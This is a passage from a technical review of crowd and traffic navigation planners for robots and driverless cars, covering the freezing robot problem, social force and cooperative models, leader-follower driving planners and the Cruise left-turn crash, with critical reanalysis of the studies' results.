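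*Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, by Trautman and Patel, states the fifth premise as a lower bound. Even the best possible planner has an average cost at least as high as it would have if it knew the future. This is true because a planner can always ignore information it does not need. But the bound applies to the costs the robot actually incurs, not the costs its planner expects. A planner with a bad forecast can calculate a low expected cost because it predicts a gap that will not be there, in which case the robot will not freeze and may hit someone.

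The argument depends mostly on premise 2 and on what "perfect" means in premise 3, where the forecast is perfect for paths that stay the same whatever the robot does. Trautman gives an example from recorded pedestrians walking shoulder to shoulder. Before they noticed someone coming the other way, their projected paths left no room between them. Once they noticed, they moved apart and the person walked through. To forecast that gap for a robot, the software would have to predict what people do when the robot heads towards them, so the forecast would depend on the robot's path.

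Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, accept the argument and warn that although a frozen robot can always take some arbitrary path, such highly evasive paths are often dangerous. Trautman (2017), in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, likewise concludes that modelling the human and the robot independently makes a planner prone to overcautious or overaggressive behaviour.

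### Frozone: less freezing without cooperation

If the argument is correct, a robot that assumes no cooperation should still freeze in dense crowds, however capable it is. Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) built such a robot in *Frozone* and sharply reduced its freezing, which at first looks like a counterexample.

Frozone uses a depth camera to track the people in front of the robot and projects each of them forward in a straight line, at a walking speed that falls when they have less space ahead. It then picks out the people who are moving closer to the robot. Their predicted positions become the corners of a "potential freezing zone", where the robot is likely to get stuck or be in someone's way. If the robot's current course would take it into the zone and too close to someone, it turns away early, by the smallest angle that avoids this. It often steers towards the nearest walker's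 current position, so that it passes behind that person.

Frozone adjusts the commands of a collision-avoidance policy that the robot has already learned by trial and error. In simulation, Sathyamoorthy and colleagues compared this combination with the policy alone, the dynamic window approach (a standard method that simulates the robot's motion a short way ahead at different possible velocities) and DenseCAvoid (a learned policy that includes pedestrian forecasts). They counted a run as freezing if the robot was stuck or oscillating for more than ten seconds. The table gives the percentage of runs with a single pedestrian in which the robot froze.

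| Planner | Head-on, from 3 m | Head-on, from 4 m | Crossing, from 3 m | Crossing, from 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic window approach | 100 | 87 | 11 | 0 |
| Learned policy alone | 100 | 100 | 23 | 11 |
| DenseCAvoid | 100 | 81 | 5 | 0 |
| Frozone with learned policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These differences are large, but the tests involved only one person, who in the head-on case walked up to the robot and stopped in front of it. The other planners froze with free space around them because they reacted too late to use it. Trautman's argument is about crowds that leave no free space, so these results don't refute it. They do show that much of the freezing happens because robots react too late, and that a robot can avoid this by using straight-line forecasts and planning somewhat ahead.

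Results were closer in the crowd tests. With 15 pedestrians in a corridor, Frozone reached its goal without a collision in 60 percent of attempts, compared with 40 percent for the dynamic window approach and 10 and 20 percent for the two learned policies. With five pedestrians moving at random, at densities of up to one person per square metre, Frozone succeeded in 60 percent of attempts and DenseCAvoid in 70 percent. Above that density, Frozone switches back entirely to the learned policy. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues say that they cannot eliminate freezing without human cooperation, and that their tests on real robots were easier because people generally cooperated.

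### The Cruise left-turn crash

On 3 June 2022 in San Francisco, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, began a left turn across oncoming traffic at an intersection with no green arrow. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), another vehicle was approaching at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25. The Cruise car's software predicted that the vehicle would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard to avoid a front-end collision. The other vehicle then left the right-turn lane, drove straight on and struck the Cruise car's rear right side. NBC San Diego reported minor injuries.

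The software acted on the forecast that the other driver would turn right, and braking would have been the correct response if that had happened. The driver went straight, so braking kept the Cruise car in the intersection, when continuing would probably have taken it clear.

Cruise defends its prediction that the other vehicle would turn right as reasonable, since the vehicle was in a right-turn lane. The police report named that vehicle as most at fault. But the vehicle's speed suggested that it would not turn. At 40 mph, a corner with a radius of 15 metres would need more than twice the grip of ordinary tyres, so the driver would have had to brake hard first. The prediction relied on people using a lane for its marked purpose, and this driver was already speeding in it. Uber's software in Tempe made a similar mistake when it classified Herzberg as a vehicle and therefore forecast that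 she would travel along the left lane.

Cruise stresses that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this type. The figure is reassuring about crashes, but it is weak evidence that the forecasts were accurate, because most wrong forecasts do no harm and nobody reports them.

After the crash, Cruise stopped its cars from making unprotected left turns and shrank its service area until it updated the software on 6 July. The recall covered 80 vehicles, and Cruise determined that the new version would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, suggested a recall notice as the right way to make the information public. Cruise acknowledged in the notice that the car might "not have correctly predicted", or reacted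 quickly enough to, a sudden change of path by a road user who was speeding and misusing a lane.

### Keeping several forecasts open

Contingency planning prepares a robot or car for several forecasts at once. The plan begins with a shared stretch, called the trunk, then splits into a separate branch for each forecast. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a car at an intersection where another car may or may not yield. The first car's plan has one branch for driving through and one for stopping. Until it is clear whether the other car will yield, the first car must take actions that keep both branches possible.

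The planner can weight each branch by its probability, so the car does not drive as if the worst were certain. But every branch, however unlikely, must still satisfy the safety constraint. Ordinary worst-case planning differs mainly in requiring one fixed sequence of actions that is safe in every future. Often the only such sequence is very cautious, or none exists.

In the crossing example, the extra flexibility gives the car a third option. It can slow down a little on the approach so that it can still stop if someone steps out. Suppose the penalty for this is 1 second if nobody steps out and the usual 4 seconds in total if somebody does. With the five walkers from before, slowing down has an expected penalty of just over 1 second, compared with 4 for yielding and 5 for going. It is better than going straight through whenever the chance of conflict is above about 0.1 percent. The car therefore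 no longer stops for five walkers unless one steps out, and it is safer with four because it slows down instead of going straight through.

This works only if the planner keeps the second branch open long enough. Zheng and colleagues suggest, purely as an illustration, that a planner might treat another driver's intention as settled once it is 95 percent sure. At the crossing, that threshold would be far too low, because a 5 percent chance of a collision carries an expected penalty of 50 seconds. The planner would need to be 99.6 percent sure before going. It also needs a second plan before the car enters a state where a crash is unavoidable. For a left turn like Cruise's, that means considering both futures before the car commits to crossing the other lane.

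In their review of the field, Zheng and colleagues conclude that engineers mostly handle faults inside the vehicle, such as a failed sensor, by having it switch to a fallback once it detects the fault. Uncertainty about what other people will do increasingly requires branching plans. They recommend combining a branching planner, which chooses the route, with a simpler safety filter, which checks the planner's commands.

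They also describe serious obstacles. The number of branches grows exponentially with the number of people. Ten walkers who may each go or yield produce 1,024 combinations, so a planner can consider only a few, and its guarantee covers only those. Many systems fix in advance when the branches separate, which can make the car needlessly cautious or leave it too little time to react. Running such planners in real time among many vehicles remains difficult.

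Branching alone also does not answer the freezing argument. According to the review, most planners that branch over several predictions of other people's movements use predictions that do not react to the car. A robot facing people walking abreast could then plan for them to drift left, drift right or keep straight on, and find its way blocked in all three cases, even though they would have moved apart if it had kept coming.

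## People who are expected to make room

People who move apart for an oncoming robot usually do so by habit, without working out what it is planning. Roboticists call this habit cooperative avoidance. A planner that includes it in its forecast can use gaps that are closed now but will open as the robot approaches.

Pedestrians in these models reason less than the word "cooperative" suggests. In *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, Helbing and Molnár argue that a walker's reactions are mostly automatic, because she meets the same situations every day and has learned what works. She decides where to go, but she doesn't need to deliberate to step around someone. In such a model, she moves aside because something is coming towards her, and never holds her ground to see whether the machine will stop first, as a strategic player might.

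### Social forces

Helbing and Molnár describe a pedestrian as if forces were acting on her:

acceleration = (v₀e − v) / τ + pushes from other people + pushes from walls + pulls from attractions + random variation

Here v is her velocity, v₀ her preferred speed, e the direction of her destination and τ the time she takes to return to her preferred velocity after a disturbance. In the simulations, v₀ averages 1.34 metres per second and τ is half a second. The forces represent her motives, since nothing physically touches her.

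The push from another person falls off exponentially with distance. With Helbing and Molnár's parameters, someone standing still d metres away produces a push of

7 × e^(−d / 0.3) m/s²

which is 1.3 m/s² at half a metre and about 0.25 at one metre. Around a moving person the zone of repulsion stretches forward into an ellipse, because she needs room for her next step. Anything outside a 200-degree field of view counts half as much.

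These rules are enough to make simulated crowds sort themselves into lanes. When two groups meet at a narrow door, they take turns going through, although no simulated walker plans to.

A robot's software can use social forces to predict how people will move, by simulating a crowd in which the robot, like each person, exerts a repulsive force. The simulated walkers move aside as the robot approaches, and the planner uses the space they are predicted to leave. The software can also apply the forces to the robot itself, so that it steers away from people. Jafari, Tsai and Liu (2026) did this in *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot*, with a wheeled robot in a corridor 3.2 metres wide. Ten volunteers walked towards it one at a time, instructed to react as they would to a bicycle on a sidewalk, so that both they and the robot would make room.

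The push depended on distance in one version and on t, the time left before a collision, in another, where it varied as e^(−(t − 2.5) / 0.2). The time-based push is negligible until about 2.5 seconds before impact and then grows twelvefold every half second. The time-based version was safer. Adding a two-second forecast of the walker's path to either version helped little, and the volunteers' ratings did not differ significantly.

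Forces fitted to how people avoid each other may not describe how they avoid robots. *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (2025) found no established parameter values for such robots in a widely used type of pedestrian simulation, so it tested 81 combinations. Day and Karamouzas (2024), in *A Study in Zucker*, measured how strongly people avoid a robot 42 cm tall. Between two people, the urge to avoid a collision rises without limit in the last 0.3 seconds before impact. With the small robot it levelled off, probably because people know they can step around or over it. A planner that used forces fitted to human crowds would therefore overestimate how strongly people avoid a small robot at the last moment.

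### Half the avoidance each

Social force models leave open how much of the avoiding each side does. *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation*, by van den Berg, Lin and Manocha, specifies the split. It starts from an older idea, the velocity obstacle, which is the set of all velocities that would make the robot collide with someone who keeps moving as they are now. A robot that always picks a velocity outside this set is safe among people who do not react to it.

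The method causes trouble when both sides use it. Suppose a robot and a walker are heading straight for each other, and will pass safely if their sideways speeds differ by 0.4 metres per second. Each swerves at the full 0.4 metres per second. A moment later, each calculates that the other's swerve is enough on its own, so both go straight again. This puts them back on a collision course, and the cycle repeats.

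To stop this, van den Berg and colleagues have each side go only halfway. The new velocity is the average of the current velocity and one that would avoid the collision without help. A velocity v′ is ruled out if

2v′ − v is in the velocity obstacle

where v is the current velocity. In the example each side now swerves by 0.2. Going straight stays ruled out for both, so neither turns back. van den Berg and colleagues prove that two parties following the rule will neither collide nor oscillate, provided they pass on the same side. They will do that automatically if each picks the permitted velocity closest to its current one.

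The proof does not cover a walker who is looking at her phone. If she keeps straight on, the robot's first swerve gives it half the sideways speed it needs. Each later planning cycle makes up half of what is still missing, bringing the robot to three quarters of that speed, then seven eighths. A robot that replans ten times a second and can turn quickly reaches 97 percent of the needed speed in half a second. One that replans or turns slowly may run out of room, especially as the sideways speed it needs grows while the two approach.

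By default, the robot and the other party split the avoidance equally, but in the general version the robot takes a share α and the other party takes 1 − α. At α = 1 the rule becomes the ordinary velocity obstacle, and the robot plans to do all the avoiding itself. Whoever sets α decides how much of the avoidance is left to people who have never agreed to do it.

### One forecast for the robot and the crowd

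Both of those methods fix in advance how people react. In 2010, Trautman and Krause introduced interacting Gaussian processes, which assign joint probabilities to what people and the robot will do. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) extended the method to people who might be going to any of several places.

The software first makes a separate forecast for everyone, including the robot, which it treats as one more member of the crowd. It then combines them:

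p(all paths) ∝ ψ × p(robot's path) × p(person 1's path) × … × p(person n's path)

Without ψ this would be an ordinary set of independent forecasts. The factor ψ makes combinations in which people or the robot come too close less likely. For every pair, at every moment, it multiplies in

1 − α e^(−d / 2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α (no relation to the share above) sets how strongly closeness counts. In practice the software draws many random combinations of paths from the separate forecasts and weights each one by ψ. The robot takes the likeliest combination and follows its own part for one step. Then it measures everyone's position and starts again.

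A simplified example shows how a joint forecast comes to expect people to make room. A robot and a walker meet head-on, and each can keep straight or step aside. Considered separately, the robot keeps straight with probability 0.9, because its goal is straight ahead, and the walker does so with probability 0.8. Let the factor ψ be 0.05 if both keep straight, 0.5 if only one steps aside and 1 if both do. For each combination of moves, the joint forecast multiplies the two separate probabilities by ψ, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

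| | Walker keeps straight | Walker steps aside |
|---|---|---|
| Robot keeps straight | 19% | 48% |
| Robot steps aside | 22% | 11% |

The robot keeps straight because the most likely outcome is that the walker steps aside. If the robot's own probability of keeping straight were 0.7, the most likely outcome would be that the robot steps aside. Who steps aside therefore depends on the probability the model assigns to each of them keeping straight.

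The rule also ignores everything except the top entry. In the model, if the robot keeps straight, there is a 29 percent chance that the walker does too. A planner that weighed that chance against the harm of a collision would not go ahead. Frequent replanning makes this much less dangerous than it sounds, because the robot soon sees whether she is moving over. But Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes its predictions describe people correctly, and that "presumably, this is untrue".

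Vemula, Muelling and Oh (2017), in *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, object that the designers wrote the interaction term by hand, so the robot's movements may not resemble what people do. They also object that the original method needed to know everyone's destination, a problem the 2013 extension had already dealt with. Their alternative learns from recordings of pedestrians how people change velocity when others are nearby. They tested it on recordings, where no one was reacting to a robot.

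### The cafeteria study

The 2013 paper reported the first large test of these ideas in an unscripted crowd. The robot had to travel 6 metres through a university cafeteria at lunchtime, between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. Overhead cameras tracked the diners, and the software received the five tracks most likely to lead to a collision. At first the diners barely noticed the robot, so the researchers built it up to roughly the shape of a human torso, with a tablet for a face and a sun hat. They attempted about 800 runs over three months and collected data on 488 of them.

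Trautman and colleagues compared five ways of driving it:

- a noncooperative planner, which forecast each person's path and likely destinations but assumed nobody would react to the robot
- basic interacting Gaussian processes, with cooperation but without the model of several destinations
- the multiple-goal version, with both
- a reactive planner, which drove straight ahead and adjusted only its speed
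- human operators with a remote control.

The researchers counted a run as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. An operator then stopped the robot, so the measure depends on that person's judgement that a collision was coming. The operator stood within a few metres of the robot on every run, which the researchers say probably influenced the crowd.

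By this measure, 63 percent of the noncooperative planner's runs were unsafe, compared with 28 percent for the basic cooperative planner and 19 percent for the multiple-goal version. The paper's headline ratio, more than three to one, compares the noncooperative planner with the multiple-goal version. The noncooperative planner had a form of the freezing robot problem. It tended to creep along the walls in search of free space, and it could not steer precisely enough to do so safely.

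The ratio exaggerates the difference, because the planners did not face equally dense crowds. The paper's counts, arranged from sparser to denser crowds, show this. (In the very sparsest crowds neither planner had an unsafe run.)

| Density band | Noncooperative: unsafe runs | Multiple-goal cooperative: unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 19 | 2 of 30 |
| 2 | 12 of 22 | 6 of 28 |
| 3 | 12 of 16 | 2 of 13 |
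| 4 | 17 of 21 | 2 of 7 |
| 5 | 19 of 21 | 4 of 9 |
| 6 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| 7 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 2 |

More than half of the cooperative planner's runs in the table come from the two sparsest bands. If it had met the same mix of crowds as the noncooperative planner, and kept its own failure rate in each band, about 32 percent of its runs would have been unsafe, which lowers the ratio between the two planners' unsafe rates to about two to one. Reweighting the noncooperative planner's runs to the cooperative planner's mix instead gives a ratio of about 2.4. The same correction reduces the basic cooperative planner's advantage from 2.25 to about 1.5. The cooperative planners still did clearly better in the middle bands, but both kinds of planner consistently failed above a density of 0.8 people per square metre.

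The reactive planner was designed to avoid unsafe runs and had none, but it stood still in crowds with an average density above 0.55 people per square metre. That result is weak evidence about reactive planning in general, because the researchers deliberately limited this planner to forward motion at no more than 0.3 metres per second. They also tried reciprocal velocity obstacles but dropped them because, with noisy tracking data, the robot behaved erratically and sometimes failed to respond to a single person walking straight at it.

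Trautman and colleagues normalised their crowd densities so that 1 person per square metre meant a shoulder-to-shoulder crowd. Their thresholds may therefore not match the same figures in other studies.

### Later tests in real crowds

In *Pedestrian-Robot Interactions on Autonomous Crowd Navigation*, Paez-Granados, He and colleagues (2022) tested reactive control at a farmers' market and a Christmas market in Lausanne. Their robot carries a standing rider, and its bumper lets it slide along whatever it touches. Over 110 trials, it kept moving through crowds whose density peaked near 1 person per square metre, which appears to refute the cafeteria result.

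The peak density makes the result look stronger than it is. Average densities were far lower, around 0.12 in most of the trials compared. In the densest group, where the rider helped to steer, the average within 2.5 metres of the robot was 0.26. The robot usually took about three times as long as on an empty street. It touched people or their belongings seven times, within safe limits of force, and sometimes drove into shops or the middle of a queue. Paez-Granados and colleagues conclude that reactive control is necessary for quick adjustments but needs a higher-level planner.

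Sathyamoorthy and colleagues claim that Frozone doesn't need people to cooperate at densities of up to 1 person per square metre, though its results in crowds were mixed. The robot in *Following Is All You Need* (2025) benefits from cooperation without modelling it. It follows someone walking in its direction, using the gap that the crowd opens for that person, and switches to a new leader if the first slows down. In a demonstration, it got through a crowded 150-metre campus corridor with more than 40 encounters, but no rival planner was tested for comparison.

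These results support a narrower claim than the 2013 paper's. A robot can get through moderately busy places without a model of cooperation, but only slowly. The cafeteria study is still the best evidence here that such a model helps in dense crowds.

### The crossing example with walkers who adjust

At the crossing, five walkers with a 0.1 percent chance each of being in the way were enough to stop the car, whose limit was a combined chance of 0.4 percent. Now suppose walkers adjust to the car by slowing slightly or changing their line, and this cuts each one's chance to 0.02 percent. For ten walkers the combined chance is

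1 − 0.9998¹⁰ ≈ 0.2 percent

The expected penalty is 2 seconds for going and 4 for yielding, so the car passes all ten. It would pass as many as 20.

The car's sensors and brakes are unchanged, so all of the improvement comes from what the planner assumes about the walkers. If three of the ten are looking at their phones and do not adjust, the true risk is about 0.44 percent and the car should yield, but it still goes because it forecasts a risk of 0.2 percent. One child with a 1 percent chance of running out would alone raise the true risk to nearly 1.2 percent.

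### People who do not make room

To avoid a machine, a person has to notice it, understand where it is heading and be able to move. A small child may not understand where it is heading, and someone on crutches may not be able to move out of the way. Wheelchair users have met delivery robots on pavements where neither could easily pass. A model fitted to crowds of healthy adults will predict that these people make room when they cannot.

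For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) walked alongside commercial delivery robots for a week in each of two Seoul districts. In the busier district, people hurried along facing forward, often distracted by their phones, and few looked down at the roughly knee-high robots, so near-collisions and last-moment swerves were frequent. In the quieter district, people strolled, and some stopped to watch the robots.

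In both places people consistently gave way, and the robots rarely moved first to avoid anyone. A blocked robot sounded a car horn or played a recorded request to let it pass. Cheon and Shin noticed that it did this only when a person was in the way, not for banners, boxes, dogs or other delivery robots. The robots' software evidently distinguished people from other obstacles, and the robots used this distinction to ask people to move.

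### Measuring the effort

A trip on which everyone steps aside looks like good navigation because most tests record collisions, completed trips and the robot's travel time. The cafeteria study measured safety and the robot's speed, so its results don't show whether the diners walked further or waited longer. In the crossing example, if each of the ten walkers loses half a second so that the car can save 4 seconds, the walkers lose 5 seconds in total, but the planner's objective includes only the car's time.

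For *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?* (2016), Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues had seven volunteers walk across a gymnasium while a robot 1.42 metres tall crossed their path at walking speed. At every moment the researchers calculated how close the walker and the robot would come if neither changed course. The robot never yielded, so any change in that predicted distance had to come from the walker.

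In 174 of 243 trials, the walker was on course to pass ahead of the robot. In 70 of those, or 40 percent, the walker let the robot go first. No walker who was on course to pass second went first instead. The walkers who gave up their lead also adjusted the most, changing the predicted passing distance by a median of 0.90 metres, compared with 0.46 metres for those already on course to pass second and 0.07 metres for those who kept a narrow lead.

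When two people cross paths, both normally adjust, and the one who passes second adjusts more. Vassallo and colleagues suggest that the volunteers gave way because they did not know how the robot would behave, had little experience of such machines and did not want to be hit by something heavy and metallic. The instructions may have contributed, since they described the robot as a moving obstacle. The study tested only seven people in a gymnasium, so it cannot establish a general rate, but the effect was in the same direction throughout. *Pedestrian-Robot Interaction Experiments in an Exit Corridor* (2018) also recorded walkers turning and slowing down to get past a robot.

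Day and Karamouzas tested whether a robot that does its share of the avoiding saves people effort. They compared how six volunteers walked in a lobby with and without a small robot. On some trials the robot drove in a straight line regardless of who was there, and on others it used one of two methods that anticipate collisions and steer away. They found no significant differences between the three ways of driving in people's speed, travel time, detours or how often a collision was less than 1.5 seconds away.

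The study had so few volunteers that it could easily have missed a real difference. Still, the explanation Day and Karamouzas offer is a problem for any rule that splits the avoidance in advance. In their account, people soon saw that the straight-driving robot would not react and made a small correction early, but they had to guess what a robot that was also trying to avoid them would do next.

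## People who respond to the machine's move

In Day and Karamouzas's lobby study, the robot that drove straight did not respond to people, and they stepped around it. A leader-follower planner is designed to make people adjust, and it chooses the machine's move based on how they are predicted to respond.

Suppose the walker in the crossing example always gives a best response. If the car goes, she yields, because she loses 4 seconds by yielding and 1,000 by going. The car then loses nothing. If the car yields, she goes, and the car loses 4 seconds. The planner therefore always chooses to go. The car has this advantage only because it moves first; with the same losses, it would yield if the walker committed first.

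Real walkers do not always respond. If 1 in 1,000 fails to, the car loses an expected 1 second by going and 4 by yielding, so it should go. If 1 in 100 fails to, it loses an expected 10 seconds by going, so it should yield. The break-even point is 1 in 250, as it was for a walker who might step off the kerb, and rates that low are hard to measure. A fleet would need to record about 750 encounters in a row without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below 1 in 250.

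### A reward function from one driver

To predict a response, the planner needs to know what the other person wants. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, the thesis behind the work on cars that merge ahead and back up at intersections, explains how the software learned this. It scores a driver's situation at each moment as a weighted sum of five features:

r_H = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w₅φ₅

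The features describe how close the driver is to the edge of the road, how well centred she is in her lane, how her speed compares with the limit, whether she is pointing along the road, and how near she is to another car. Sadigh chose the features by hand. The weights w come from recorded driving, on the assumption that people mostly do what scores well:

P(u_H | x, w) = exp(R_H(u_H)) / (the sum of exp(R_H) over everything she could have done, including u_H)

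R_H is the sum of r_H over a few seconds. The formula gives a manoeuvre a higher probability the more its total reward exceeds that of the alternatives. The software then searches for the weights that make the recorded driving as probable as possible.

The recordings came from one person driving in a simulator. The automated cars around that driver drove routes computed in advance, so the driver couldn't influence them. This is a good way to collect examples of someone following, but it doesn't show what drivers do when they think the other car might give way.

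### Planning through the response

The car tries to improve its plan by small changes, and for each change it has to know what happens to its own reward. There is a direct effect, such as getting further down the road, and an indirect one through the other driver:

change in R_R = direct effect + (effect of u_H on R_R) × (change in u_H caused by u_R)

The last factor is the hard one, because u_H is itself the solution to the driver's own problem. Sadigh obtains it from a fact about any smooth maximum, which is that the slope there is zero. If the car changes its plan slightly, the driver's best response must shift by just enough to keep her slope at zero, and that gives

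du_H / du_R = −(∂²R_H / ∂u_H²)⁻¹ × (∂²R_H / ∂u_H ∂u_R)

In a toy model, a car pushes u metres into a driver's lane and she makes b metres of room. She dislikes both making room and having too little of it, so her reward is −½b² − ½k(u − b)², where k is the weight she puts on keeping clear. Her best response is b = u × k / (1 + k). If k is 3, she makes 75 cm of room for each metre the car pushes in. If k is 0.25, she makes 20 cm. A planner that has learned k = 3 but meets a driver with k = 0.25 will therefore get 55 cm less room than it expects for every metre it pushes in.

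The real planner plans only a short time ahead before it replans, and it assumes that the driver knows exactly what the car will do in that time. Sadigh argues that people can extrapolate a car's motion over such a short period, but accepts that the model would fail against anyone acting as an adversary.

### What the user study tested

Ten licensed drivers took part in Sadigh's first study, using a steering wheel and pedals with a top-down view of the road. In the control condition, the automated car's objective rewarded speed and penalised collisions. In the experimental condition, it also rewarded the car for a particular effect on the human driver. One version subtracted the square of the driver's speed, so slowing her down raised the car's score. Another rewarded the car for the driver's position to the left or right, and a third was meant to get her to cross an intersection first.

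The car produced all these effects with manoeuvres such as merging ahead and blocking two lanes. Every comparison was statistically significant (p < 0.001). In the slowing scenario, people's behaviour changed in the intended direction but did not match the model's prediction.

The results show that a car can influence drivers when doing so is part of its objective. They are weaker evidence that the follower model improves ordinary driving, because the thesis describes two conditions in which the car had different objectives. (Dragan describes the baseline differently, as a car that treats the person as an obstacle.) A later summary by Sadigh in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020) calls the resulting actions more assertive, more efficient and "in many settings safer". The study measured speed, position and who went first, so it supports the first two descriptions better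 than the third. Its sample of ten people was also too small to reveal a failure rate of 1 in 100 or lower.

The machine can also use its influence to help the person. Dragan gives the example of a robot arm that hands someone a mug. People tend to grab an object in whatever way is comfortable at that moment, even if they then have to twist their wrist to put it on a shelf. The robot predicts this short-sighted response and holds the mug so that the comfortable grip also works well for the shelf. The leader-follower calculation is much the same as in the merging car, except that the robot's objective is the person's comfort, while the car slowed the driver for its own benefit.

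### Looking further ahead with a noisy follower

Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that the earlier model makes the human a "pure follower" who takes the car's whole future path as fixed and plans around it. It is tolerable to assume that a driver knows the car's plan for the next half second, but this becomes implausible over five seconds, when she also has time to affect the plan, for example by closing the gap.

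Their planner works on two levels. The lower level is detailed, like Sadigh's planner, and plans half a second ahead in steps of a tenth of a second. The upper level plans five seconds ahead in half-second steps, using a much simpler description of the road. It keeps only the distance between the two cars, their relative speed and their positions across the road, and it assumes that a car can reach any reasonable sideways speed instantly. This reduces the description of the two cars from eight numbers, which is too many for an exhaustive calculation, to four, which fit on a grid of about 227,000 cells.

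The upper level starts at the end of the five seconds and works backwards. For each cell and each action the car could take, it computes how the human would respond and what the two sides could expect afterwards. The human therefore reacts to what the car is doing now, instead of to a plan she cannot see, and she also considers how the car will behave later. This goes part of the way towards an equilibrium model, in which each side tries to influence the other. The computation produces a table of the long-run value of every situation. The lower level adds that value to the end of its half-second plan, so the car heads for positions that will be good later.

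The human in the upper level is also noisy. She picks each action with a probability that rises with its value to her:

P(a_H | s, a_A) ∝ exp(β × Q_H(s, a_A, a_H))

Here s is the situation, a_A is the automated car's action, a_H is the human's action, and Q_H is the total reward she can expect if she takes a_H. The number β sets how reliably she picks the best option: at random when β is zero, and always the best one when β is very large.

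Fisac and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated two-lane highway with a simulated human driver. With only the lower level, the car completed an easy merge, but slowly. In a harder merge, it passed the human but never moved into her lane. When it started behind her in the same lane, it sped up, then braked and stayed behind. With the upper level added, the car completed all three maneuvers. In one version, it first drove up close behind the human to press her to change lanes, and overtook on the other side if she did not. It did this because its objective included a preference for being ahead of her. Fisac and colleagues point out that a designer could add terms for the comfort and safety of others.

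The car overtook when β, the confidence in the human model, was 1. It stayed behind when β was below 0.3, because a less predictable human was more likely to do something that ended in a collision. The designer therefore controls how assertive the car is by setting β.

In Fisac and colleagues' two-level car, the lower level normally ignored the indirect effect described above, which runs through the driver's response. When they included the term for this effect, both versions of the car tried to merge before they had passed the human in the harder merging scenario, and hit her. The term is mathematically correct if the driver responds as modelled, but including it made the car rely on room that she had not yet made.

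### Overconfidence that people will yield

A machine can recover from many bad forecasts by replanning. Dragan describes an online study in which 234 people each split the stops on a route with a robot avatar. The teams finished significantly faster when the robot replanned after every stop than when it kept to its first plan. A wrong guess in that game set the team back a few moves, but a merging car may already be halfway across the line when it gets evidence that the other driver is not yielding.

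Even a small error in the learned reward can make the car's plan unsafe. Sadigh tested this by assuming that a driver's true reward for any manoeuvre differs from the learned one by at most δ. The driver's preferred manoeuvre could then score up to 2δ below the best one under the learned reward, because its learned score may be δ too low and the other's δ too high. Software searched all the manoeuvres within that margin for the one that was worst for the car. In a simulated lane change, the car's plan stayed safe until δ reached 0.11, but at an intersection it failed at 0.025.

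To estimate δ in practice, Sadigh asked a person 100 times to choose between two trajectories, and compared the answers with the learned reward. The estimate was 0.1, at a confidence level of 0.74. The intersection plan could therefore tolerate only a quarter of the error that the model probably contained. The lane-change plan could tolerate slightly more than that error, but the margin was too small to be reassuring.

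A driver may also have the expected goals and never notice the car. The noisy follower does not represent this well. In the crossing example, suppose 1 walker in 250 steps in front of a car that is going. Stepping out loses her 996 seconds more than yielding, so β has to be about 0.0055 per second. But with that β, a walker would cross in front of a car that has stopped for her only 50.6 percent of the time, because saving 4 seconds would hardly sway her. One noise setting cannot describe both choices. The formula treats every mistake as a poor weighing of losses, which makes mistakes with large losses extremely rare. Someone looking at her phone has not weighed the losses at all, so a large penalty for being hit does not make her more likely to notice the car.

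The remaining source of overconfidence is the data. Suppose a log holds 1,000 encounters at a crossing. In 900 the walker is watching the road and would stop for a car that went. In the other 100 she is on her phone and would not. Human drivers look at her before they decide, and they go in 600 of the 900 encounters and in just 1 of the 100. The log then shows 601 cars that went, 600 of which got the road to themselves. A model trained on it learns that

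P(walker yields | car went) = 600 / 601 = 99.8 percent

The expected cost of going appears to be 1.7 seconds, and the planner goes. But it needs a different quantity, usually written with "do" to mark an action that someone imposes from outside:

P(walker yields | do(car goes)) = 900 / 1,000 = 90 percent

The true expected loss from going at every opportunity is 100 seconds. Statisticians call the first quantity conditional and the second interventional. They differ because the drivers in the log went when they could see that it was safe. Walkers yielded to those cars, but would not always yield to a car that went at every opportunity. The gap would close if the model also received the direction of the walker's gaze and learned to use it. It remains wherever human drivers use a cue that the sensors or the log leave out.

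In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021), a project with Waymo, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues tried to answer the planner's question, "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" They trained a network on 19 million recorded scenes to predict the paths of other vehicles, given the path that one vehicle went on to take. The average error was about 10 percent lower than for predictions made without that path.

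Some of the gain probably reflects real influence, since a car that changes lanes does make the one behind it slow down. But the network is given the first vehicle's entire future. If that vehicle pulls out in the fourth second, the network can infer that the other driver had started to slow two seconds earlier. That improves the forecast on logged data without showing what would happen if the car pulled out regardless. The measure Tolstaya and colleagues propose for how strongly two vehicles interact has the same limitation, because it is symmetric and gives the same number whichever vehicle influences the other. It works well for finding interactive scenes in a large dataset and deciding which vehicles deserve the most computing time, since neither task requires knowing the direction of influence.

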